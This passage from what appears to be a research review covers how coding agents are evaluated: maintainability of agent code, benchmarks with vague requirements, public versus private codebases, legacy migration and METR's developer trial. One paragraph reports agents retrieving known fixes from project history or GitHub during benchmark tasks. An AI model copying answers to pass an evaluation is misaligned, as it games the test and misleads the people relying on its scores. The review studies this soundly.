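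Another possible explanation is that SWE-Maintain used newer models. In CodeThread, GPT-5 already showed no overall loss. The models in CodeThread may also have memorised well-known projects, which would have favoured the developers' code. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own study, but point out that the developers' code should then also have had an advantage when the agent's code worked, and it did not.

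Neither study found that standard measures of complexity predict when agent code will make the next task fail. The clearest causes of failure so far are visible faults and behaviour that the tests missed. Poor structure could still lower scores by a few points.

### Developers extending AI-assisted code

Human developers might struggle with code that an agent can handle. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran the first randomised experiment on this question, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some first added a search feature to a small Java recipe website, producing 39 solutions with AI help and 37 without. Another 75 developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended the search to cover cost, without using AI.

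| Result after the second change | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a score based on signs of poor design. It comes from CodeScene, the code analysis company where Borg works. None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the result provides no evidence of harm but can't rule out a substantial slowdown.

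The researchers wanted at least 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave the study a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Time was also hard to measure, because about half of all participants took breaks and many later estimated how long they had worked. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. Many of the others may never have started, but anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing is missing from the results.

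The second task may have been too small for design to matter much. One participant reported needing fewer than ten lines of code. The code itself differed somewhat. Among developers who extended AI-assisted solutions, 55% made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of the others. But developers who extended solutions written without AI more often introduced functions that pass around many simple values instead of grouping them.

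Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. The researchers saw no case of an autonomous agent doing the whole first task. The study therefore covers code that developers wrote with AI help, and its results may have little bearing on code that an agent writes largely alone. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with agent-written code. Patel and colleagues considered adding human developers to CodeThread but decided against it because they would have had to recruit too many.

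### Whether agents remove the need for maintainable code

The blog post *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* points out that much of software engineering exists because people have to work on the same program for years. One could therefore argue that maintainability will matter less once agents do the maintenance, since an agent can read thousands of lines in minutes and doesn't get bored making the same edit in ten places. Code might then only need to be clear enough for agents.

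SWE-Maintain partly supports this argument, since agents did about as well on their own working code as on the developers'. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026), a study from SonarSource, tests it more directly by comparing pairs of projects with the same architecture and behaviour but different levels of complexity and numbers of rule violations. Other agents had created the pairs by cleaning up messy projects or making clean ones worse. Across 660 trials, Claude Code had the same pass rate on clean and messy code, but on clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) and returned to files it had already opened 34% less often.

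SonarSource sells code-quality tools, so it had no commercial reason to find that the pass rate stayed the same. But because each pair shared an architecture, the experiment tested local untidiness rather than poor overall design. The token saving is also modest, and cleaning up the code might cost a company more than it saves.

Code quality seems to matter more for weaker models. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) had models refactor code and checked whether it still behaved the same. Medium-sized models broke code with high CodeHealth scores significantly less often than code with low scores, while Claude Code showed no significant difference. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found that AI tools also write more effective tests for healthy code. If stronger agents are less sensitive to messy code, older results will overstate how much it affects them.

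Maintainability could still matter because maintenance takes time away from new work. *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* illustrates this with a simple model in which each month of writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the first year and 5 days in every later year. The share of a team's time left for new work falls to about 65% after a year and eventually to about an eighth. If agents doubled the amount of code written each month without making it quicker to maintain, each month would create 20 days of maintenance in the first year and 10 in every later year. The figures are illustrative, and agents could also speed up maintenance.

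The argument also assumes that people no longer need to understand the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students who used the agent completed more of the game but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it before did only slightly better than the others, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for how complete their first version had been.

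The participants were students using GPT-4.1, an older model, so the effect may differ for professionals using current agents. The study still gives a reason to want readable code, because students understood their programs better when the agent had written simpler code. Someone who doesn't understand a program will find it hard to review an agent's changes or take over when the agent fails.

Pan and colleagues advise teams to run all earlier tests after every agent change, and say that teams do not need to review the code for style or structure to protect later maintenance. The advice about tests is sound, but their evidence is too limited to justify dropping structural review. In the parse_crontab example, a narrow fix that a reviewer might have noticed passed the tests for two tasks before it caused a failure.

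## Tests with vague requirements

Developers typically name a problem and leave the coding agent to work out the rest, whereas benchmark descriptions usually specify many of the details. An agent with a high resolve rate may therefore do worse on ordinary requests. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this by giving agents less information about a task or making them ask for it.

### Why benchmark descriptions are so detailed

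Automatic tests need fixed names and fixed answers, so benchmark builders write function names, output formats and unusual cases into the description.

Snorkel AI reproduces a long example from SWE-bench Pro, in which the agent must make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up books in Google Books when Amazon has no record of them. The instruction is 6,008 characters long and mentions about 39 names from the code. It gives the location, inputs and outputs of the new functions, lists ten fields to copy from each record, and includes a requirement to log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match. An engineer on the project might have made the same request in one sentence, such as "If Amazon doesn't have a book, try Google Books."

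The instruction also specifies a general class for lookup workers and an Amazon version that extends it. This design affects how easily someone can add another source later.

Benchmark builders also filter out vague tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a paper describing a large collection of tasks, includes a prompt for a language model to rate how clearly each issue specifies what to do.

### One request with two readings

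*SWE-Interact* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements of a task for the web browser qutebrowser. The agent has to write a function, `parse_duration`, that converts a duration such as "1m1s" to milliseconds. If a user asked only for that, one programmer might read a plain "60" as seconds, because people often give short durations in seconds, and return 60,000. Another might read it as milliseconds, because the function returns milliseconds, and return 60. Both versions would return 61,000 for "1m1s".

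The short request allows either reading, but the test has to compare the result with one number:

```python
assert parse_duration("60") == 60000
```

The second programmer fails. The task also requires the function to return −1 for a negative duration, where many programmers would raise an error. An agent with an even chance of guessing each of these details would get both right one time in four. If there were five such details, it would get them all right one time in 32.

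A benchmark builder can avoid this by stating the answers in the description, but that makes the request unrealistic. A test that accepts both 60 and 60,000 would be fair to the agent, but it couldn't check whether the function does what the user needs. Tests that adapt to each solution, as in Senior SWE-Bench, remove the need to give function names, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is acceptable. The remaining option is to let the agent ask for the missing details.

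### Rewriting the description

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 messages that developers typed to coding agents with the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. (It is unrelated to Specific Labs' Real-SWE.) About 64% of the messages contained only a statement of the problem, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark descriptions. Among bug reports, 5% of the messages included the expected behavior, compared with 74% of the descriptions. The messages averaged 1,427 characters, which is not especially short, so the main difference is in what they contain.

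These messages may make real requests look vaguer than they are. The researchers excluded text the user didn't write, including 523 plans that Claude Code had written and that opened a session. Such a plan probably gives an agent much more detail than a typed message does.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on scores by rewriting 381 benchmark tasks to match the typed messages. They kept the problem statement, sometimes with a little background, and made the wording more casual. One Django task became "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." They did not change the tests, and agents could still read Pro's lists of function names in a separate document.

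All seven models did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Withholding the function names as well would probably have lowered scores further. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes but 3.7 for new features, perhaps because a feature request already describes what the program should do.

An experiment with four of the models supports this explanation. The researchers removed one type of information at a time from the bug reports. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered the resolve rate by 8.0 points, while removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and other background lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. Casual wording had no consistent effect. *Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier study, also turned benchmark tasks into user-style messages, but Kim and colleagues point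 out that it changed several properties of each description at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

The shorter requests also changed the ranking. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, although only one point had separated those places on the original descriptions. The study didn't include any of the leading models of 2026, which may be better at working out missing requirements from the code.

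### Whether agents notice the gaps

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, removed much more information. They had GPT-4o reduce all 500 Verified issues to summaries too abstract to solve a task from. They then gave agents either the summary or the full issue and let them ask questions. A good agent would ask questions when given a summary and start work when given the full issue.

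Without encouragement, the six models almost never asked for clarification. When told to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When told that success depended on having all the details, it failed to ask about only 18%, and it asked unnecessarily about 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged.

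Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the summaries were obviously incomplete. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on gaps that are harder to spot. Human annotators removed, made vague or contradicted three to five details in each of 150 Pro tasks. For example, one description says to handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it, converting it to a standard form or leaving it to other code. Agents could ask questions at any time but got answers only about the planted gaps.

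With complete information, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 67% to 85% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to find the gaps in the requirements themselves, they passed 1% to 9%. They asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps.

The sharp drop in pass rates overstates the problem, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of finding each gap, it would find all four in a task about 1.5% of the time. In everyday work, an agent can fill many gaps by reading the code or following convention. The share of gaps found is more informative than the pass rate, but it is also low. Training may raise it. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it found more of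 the gaps and passed more tasks.

### How much asking recovers

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, the models recovered much of the performance they had lost on vague issues. GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, while DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3.1 reached 59% and 54% of theirs.

Models may also have solved some of the vague tasks from memory. In a task about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder relied on date standards and correctly guessed what the user wanted without exploring much of the code. It could have been using general knowledge or remembering the actual fix. If memory helps with famous projects, experiments based on SWE-bench will underestimate how much vague requests reduce performance on private code.

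*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses newer material: 100 tasks built from jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. Several of the researchers work for Upwork. The agent questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further contact. It gets credit only if the result passes every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. Each score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

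Two smaller models also attempted the tasks without asking anything and with the complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and just over half of it for GLM. Some of that gain came from learning details such as the commands and output format, rather than from understanding the client's business. The acceptance tests run the software in a fixed way, so an agent that doesn't ask may have to guess these details. The instructions told the agents to ask about them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have noticed unprompted that they were missing.

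Li and colleagues quizzed each model on the requirements after its conversation with the client. Even for initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the models' error rates ranged from about 3% to 6%.

### Correcting the agent along the way

When a benchmark scores only one attempt at a vague request, the agent has no chance to correct a misunderstanding. In practice, a user who sees the program wait 60 milliseconds instead of 60 seconds can correct it with one sentence. A low score may therefore understate how useful an agent is, and the large gains from asking questions in SWE-Clar support this view.

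However, agents don't always make good use of corrections. Raghavendra and colleagues converted 75 tasks from Pro and two other benchmarks into conversations. A simulated user, modeled on demanding developers in records of real sessions, makes a brief request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements one at a time. GPT-5.5 resolved 48.0% of the tasks when given the full description and 24.7% through conversation, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%. The conversations also cost 3.5 times as much for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 times as much for Opus.

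Technical bugs and forgotten requirements were the most common faults in the failed attempts, at about a third each. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned a necessary requirement, which is a flaw in the benchmark. With a more forthcoming user, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each resolved 29.3% of tasks, still far below their scores with full descriptions.

This experiment doesn't refute the argument that users can clarify a vague request, because no agent attempted the request without a user. It suggests that a requirement helps an agent less when it arrives late. The simulated user could read the code but not run it, whereas a real developer would probably try the program and report some of the bugs. That takes time. The conversations averaged about seven user messages per task, and a company comparing agents would have to count the user's effort as well as the final result.

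Apart from the refactoring tasks in SWE-Interact, the scores in these studies mainly measure what the finished program does. A vague request leaves more of the design to the agent, so maintainability should depend more on the agent's judgement. However, the experiments provide little evidence on whether the resulting code is easy to change.

### Progress where answers are hard to check

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 evaluations of public AI models on tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at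 coding. In METR's original results, time horizons doubled every four months.

Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither task involves maintaining software, so the results are only indirect evidence about design decisions in code. Grading designs as "useful" or "not useful" can also hide progress, since a design that needs one correction gets the same grade as a worthless one.

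Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that AI companies improve models by rewarding correct solutions, which is easiest when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes a similar point about its finding that progress has sped up in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Maintainability is hard to verify this way because a poor design may cause no trouble until someone needs to change the code months later. It is therefore risky to assume that agents' design decisions are improving as fast as their test scores.

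## Tests on private and legacy code

The benchmarks in the previous sections mostly use popular open-source projects. Companies also want agents to work on private code, some of it decades old. A few newer benchmarks test agents on private code, and others test whether they can move old programs to newer versions, frameworks or languages. Agents score lower on private code than on similar public code, but the reason is not yet clear.

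### How company code differs

A language model's training data probably includes Django's source code and years of tutorials, questions and bug reports about it. But the data includes nothing about a typical company's billing system, so a coding agent has to learn how that system works while doing the task.

Agents working on private code may also have far more of it to search. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that review code, with some tasks from two company codebases. The two codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for open-source projects.

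A SWE-bench agent gets one complete project and a working set of tests. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes large organisations where work spans many interdependent codebases, in several languages with separate build tools. No single account has access to everything, and the tests are incomplete or too slow to run in full after every change. Jarmak therefore leaves open whether results from a public benchmark with one codebase per task apply there.

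Some of the knowledge engineers need exists only in employees' heads, such as why one customer pays a different price or which odd behaviour in the software another department relies on. A new engineer can ask a colleague, but an agent in a benchmark usually can't.

### SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks

SWE-bench Pro allows the most direct comparison, because Scale AI used the same method to build the benchmark's public and commercial tasks. The 276 commercial tasks come from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. In both sets, the agent receives a list of requirements and any function names that the tests need.

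In 2025, Deng and colleagues published results for Claude Sonnet 4 on public and commercial tasks. With a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, it scored 17.6% on the public tasks. It scored 9.1% on the commercial tasks, apparently under similar limits. The paper's main results list a score of 42.7% on the public tasks, but those runs had a much larger budget, so 17.6% is the fairer figure to compare with the commercial score.

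The table uses these limited runs for 2025. The 2026 scores on Deng and colleagues' commercial tasks come from Morph's September copy of Scale AI's leaderboard. Morph sells AI models and coding tools.

| Year | Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | −8.5 |
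| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | −3.4 |
| 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 |
| | Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 |

All four 2026 models ran in the mini-SWE-agent harness on both sets. The table omits models whose two scores may come from different harnesses or limits, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which has an apparent gap of 22.5 points.

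Every model did worse on the commercial tasks. The gaps for the two Claude Opus models and Gemini 2.5 Pro are small enough to be due to chance, but the other five are larger than their margins of error.

The trend is more encouraging, because scores have improved on commercial code as well as public code. The best commercial score in the table rose from 17.8% to 51.5%, or 34 points, while the best public score rose by 36 points. Changes in harness and budget contributed to both rises. The commercial scores are out of date, because Scale AI's leaderboards have not changed since July 2026 and don't include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

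### Real-SWE

The tasks in Real-SWE, which Specific Labs released in September 2026, come from private code licensed from other companies. The codebases include an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each of ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 scored runs.

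One task is to fix a service that issues invoices without tax. The instruction is a single paragraph of business rules:

- Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax provider based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax.
- An exempt customer pays no tax, whatever the business's setting.
- The service must use the provider's test system or its live system, depending on the business's account.
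- If the provider rejects an address, the service must report the problem and still issue the invoice.
- After the customer pays, the service must report the sale to the provider under the invoice's number.
- Invoices between European parties must show both sides' VAT registrations.

The instruction doesn't name the files to change or the functions to create. The agent has to find out how the service stores exemptions and account types, then connect the code to simulated versions of the tax provider and a ledger database. An agent that applied each business's own rate before checking for exemptions could get most invoices right and still overcharge exempt customers.

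A program grades each run as a pass or a fail, so one missed rule can fail the whole task. Specific Labs says that everything the program checks must be in the instruction or reasonably discoverable in the code and tools. The top score was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but some of the failed runs may have missed only one rule. Such a run could still save an engineer a lot of work if the engineer could find the rule it missed.

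The other scores range from 33.8% for GPT-6 Astra to 16.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are very rough because the test has only ten tasks, and ExpertCrowd-SWE ranks the top two models in the opposite order. Specific Labs has paid for access to private code, so it also has a commercial reason to show that such code is a harder test.

### Possible causes of the gap

GPT-5.6 Sol's developer-reported score on the public Pro tasks is 64.6%, 48 points higher than its Real-SWE score. Most of this gap probably comes from differences other than private code, such as Real-SWE's less detailed instructions and the need to connect several services. Within SWE-bench Pro, where the public and private tasks are more alike, the gaps in the table are at most 16 points.

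Even the smaller gap within Pro has several possible causes. The agent may find unfamiliar code harder to work with, or the private tasks may simply be harder. It may lack information that the company's engineers have. On public code, it may also have had an unfair advantage because it had seen the answers. Each explanation calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
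|---|---|
| Known answers | Old and new tasks in the same public projects |
| Unfamiliar code | New tasks of equal difficulty in public and private projects |
| Harder tasks | Public and private tasks that take engineers equally long |
| Missing information | The same private tasks with and without the company's notes |

Two benchmarks come close to the first comparison. *SWE-rebench* (2025) tests models on a steady supply of recent tasks from public projects and compares the results with SWE-bench Verified. It found that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on Verified. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch for 91 public projects. According to Epoch AI, the solutions were never submitted to those projects, so they are new even when a model is familiar with the project. Comparing DeepSWE scores with scores on equally difficult new tasks in private code would show how much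 that familiarity helps, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

While working on a task, agents can also find the fix in the project's later history or download it from GitHub. A user of mini-SWE-agent reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found fixes in the project history for 21 of 100 Pro tasks. Downloading works only for public code, so it would widen the gap between public and private scores even if the private code were no harder.

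This might explain part of GPT-5.4's unusually large drop. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7 points on Scale AI's public tasks but is 4 points behind on the commercial tasks. It was also 6 points behind on the public tasks when the safety organisation CAIS compared the models using a different harness and tried to block copying. Its lead on Scale AI's public leaderboard may therefore come partly from how those runs were set up, although the change of harness alone could have reversed the order.

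Missing information can lower scores by more than the gap between the two sets. When Deng and colleagues withheld the requirements and function names from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some of the additional failures were probably correct solutions whose names didn't match those in the tests. The commercial tasks included the requirements and names, so their scores don't show how agents would do if they had to discover a company's requirements themselves.

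The choice of projects may matter as much as any of these causes. Deng and colleagues report that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some public projects, while some models solved more than half in others. The public set has only 11 projects and the commercial set has 18. If the projects' average scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a gap of up to about 11 points between the two sets could arise by chance. On that assumption, only GPT-5.4's gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

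Other research also finds large differences between projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that differences between projects account for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve. Projects differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than in how they handled humans'. In *ISO-Bench* (2026), agents try to speed up two programs that run language models, and the best agent on one program was among the worst on the other. A company with one main codebase could see much better or worse results than a benchmark average suggests, so testing agents on its own past tasks would be more informative.

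### Java upgrades and framework migrations

Older companies, unlike most startups, often have working programs that depend on outdated technology. They want to modernise these programs without changing their behaviour, so a grader for this kind of task has to check that the new program behaves like the old one.

The simplest check is to run the project's existing tests. In *MigrationBench* (2025), an agent is told to upgrade a whole project from Java 8, released in 2014, to Java 17 and make it build and pass its tests. *JMigBench* (2026) narrows the task to single functions and pairs each Java 8 function with a version for Java 11. That makes it easier to see which language changes a model handles well, but it leaves out most of the work on configuration and dependencies. Running the existing tests also shows little when a project has few of them, and if it has none, any upgrade that compiles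 will pass.

Changing an application's framework is a bigger job. The framework is the software that determines how the application handles web requests, stores data and connects its parts. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tests migrations between three Java frameworks: Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. In one of its examples, three lines of Spring code that fetch records become 14 lines in Jakarta EE. The developer also has to write database queries that Spring had generated and create configuration files that refer to parts of the code by name. If one of these names is wrong, the program can compile but fail when it runs.

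The old project's tests are little use here, because many depend on classes that the migration replaces. Experts therefore wrote each of 34 applications in all three frameworks, which gives 204 possible migrations, and tested them from the outside. The tests open pages, submit forms and check the responses and stored data. All three versions had to pass before an application entered the benchmark.

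Five agents attempted the migrations, and only one migration passed all of its tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best on the five larger applications. Its code compiled in 87% of cases and started in 40%, but passed only 12% of the tests. On the 29 smaller applications, Gemini CLI did best, passing 15%. Checking only whether the migrated programs compiled and started would greatly overestimate these agents.

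These applications come from public examples, so agents can score poorly even on public code. However, some of the failures may reflect strict tests or missing guidance. The experts who wrote the three versions also wrote the tests, which may enforce details that an agent could reasonably change. Without written guidance called "skills", 7% of Gemini's migrated applications started, compared with 61% with it. The results come from one attempt per task, with models from the first half of 2026.

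Companies' own reports can look far better than benchmark results. The payments company Stripe said that Claude Fable 5 completed a migration in a 50-million-line Ruby codebase in one day, and estimated that a team would have needed more than two months. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) points out that the claim became public through Anthropic's announcement of the model. The claim doesn't necessarily conflict with ScarfBench's results, because repeating one simple change thousands of times may be easier than moving a small application to a different framework. Readers would need to know what changed and how Stripe checked the result to judge the claim.

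### COBOL and code without tests

COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, still runs important systems in banking, insurance and government. Few universities teach it, and companies rarely publish their COBOL code. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) argues that researchers need realistic examples to properly test tools for modernising these systems and to learn when to trust those tools. It proposes having AI agents generate COBOL programs and then degrade them until they resemble old production code. Outsiders will find it hard to check how realistic these programs are because they have little real code for comparison.

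Existing COBOL benchmarks mostly test single files, but a company's mainframe system can consist of many connected programs. Even on single files, *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that general coding models struggled to write good COBOL. They were much better at translating COBOL into Java than the reverse, so a model that can help a company leave COBOL may be much less useful for maintaining the COBOL it still has. Experienced COBOL developers in the study saw such models as aids rather than independent developers.

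Old programs often have few tests, which makes an agent's mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a bank uses an agent to translate a COBOL program into Java, and the program charges 1.25% interest. On a balance of 1,000.50 euros, the exact amount is 12.50625 euros. COBOL drops the extra digits by default, so the original program charges 12.50, while a Java version that rounds to the nearest cent charges 12.51. On a balance of 1,000 euros, both charge 12.50, so a test with that balance would miss the difference.

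An agent normally runs a project's tests to check that it hasn't broken anything. If there are none, it can write its own, but an agent that wrongly assumes the program rounds to the nearest cent may build that mistake into both the new code and the tests. Grading also requires a record of correct behaviour, which is why SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro keep only changes that came with tests. Even Pro's commercial tasks therefore come from work that the startups had tested, and provide little evidence of how agents handle untested code.

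One solution is to treat the old program as the record of correct behavior. A grader can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, but it needs inputs that reach the unusual cases. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes a way to find more of these inputs when moving COBOL to Java. An automatic search looks for inputs that reach new branches of the program. When the search stops making progress, an AI agent tries changes that might let it continue, and the method checks whether the old and new programs still produce the same outputs.

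A company doesn't always want new code to match the old program. The same paper describes faults that have become part of how a system works because people have relied on them for years. The bank's rounding rule could be an old mistake or a term in its customers' contracts. Comparing outputs can show where the programs differ, but someone who knows the business has to decide which version is right.

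Comparing outputs also doesn't show whether the new program is easier to maintain, which is often the reason for replacing the old one. An agent could translate a COBOL program into Java line by line and keep its long procedures and shared variables. Every output might match, but the company's Java developers would still struggle to change the code.

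## Trials with working developers

Even a benchmark built from a company's own code measures only what an agent achieves alone. A developer using an agent at work also spends time writing the request, waiting, reading the result and deciding whether to use it. Randomised trials include that time. Researchers randomly choose which developers may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the AI rather than from differences between developers who choose to use it and those who don't.

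### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

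Each developer listed real tasks from the project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. If AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none; otherwise, they could use no generative AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted all their work to the project's normal review and reported how long they had worked on each task before and after review. They completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

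| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers were therefore slower with AI, and even after finishing they believed it had made them faster.

In the raw averages, the AI tasks took 34% longer. But these tasks also looked slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

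log T = α + β × A + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. The effect of AI on task time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

Errors in self-reported times don't seem to explain the result. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. But the trial's confidence interval only just excludes zero, and it gets somewhat wider if the calculation accounts for which 16 developers happened to take part. The trial is much stronger evidence against the large time savings everyone had forecast than for a slowdown.

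### Explanations for the slowdown

Developers could have ignored the AI whenever it didn't help, so a slowdown needs explaining. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors and found evidence for five:

- Optimism: developers thought AI was saving them time, so they kept using it.
- Familiarity: the slowdown was larger on tasks where developers already had a lot of relevant experience.
- Size: developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex codebases, where it sometimes made unrelated changes they then had to find and remove.
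- Reliability: developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI code.
- Unwritten knowledge: one developer described a line that had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no way of knowing.

The evidence pointed against six other possible causes of the slowdown, including outdated models and cheating. It was unclear whether more practice would have helped. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the slowdown did not shrink over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then reported over 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including that person reduced the estimated speedup to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues warn that such subgroups are too small for firm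 conclusions.

Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% went on using Cursor.

### How a high resolve rate and a slowdown can both be true

Benchmark scores would have suggested that AI saves developers time. In METR's review of 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. If every success had saved the developer all the time the task needed and every failure had added no time, AI would have reduced working time by 38%, which happens to match the machine-learning experts' forecast.

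Neither assumption is realistic. A benchmark's grading program immediately reports which patches pass, but a developer has to read and test a patch to judge whether it is good. The passing patches in that review also needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average.

Suppose a task takes a developer 80 minutes by hand, close to the average for those 18 tasks. The developer hands it to an agent, reviews the patch, and either repairs it or eventually gives up and starts again. The figures in this table are invented, except for the 26 minutes of repair.

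| Minutes spent | Patch accepted | Patch rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and waiting | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewing and testing | 10 | 10 |
| Repairing | 26 | 15 |
| Writing the code by hand | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 46 | 115 |

An accepted patch saves 34 minutes and a rejected one adds 35. If the developer accepts 40% of the patches, ten tasks that would take 800 minutes by hand take 74 minutes longer, a slowdown of 9%. If the developer accepts 80%, the same tasks take 202 minutes less, a saving of 25%. The developer breaks even at an acceptance rate of about 51%. An agent with a resolve rate of 60% would fall below that if the developer rejected a third of its passing patches.

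The result also depends on how fast the developer works without help. Someone new to the project might need 160 minutes by hand and, if the other figures stayed the same, would save 15% even at a 40% acceptance rate. Reviewing unfamiliar code would probably take longer too, so the real saving would be smaller.

The example overstates the time spent checking compared with METR's trial, probably because developers in the trial often used AI for only part of a task. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The example also leaves out everything that happens after the merge. If an accepted patch makes a later change take 34 minutes longer, that cancels the time saved.

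### Developers who won't work without AI

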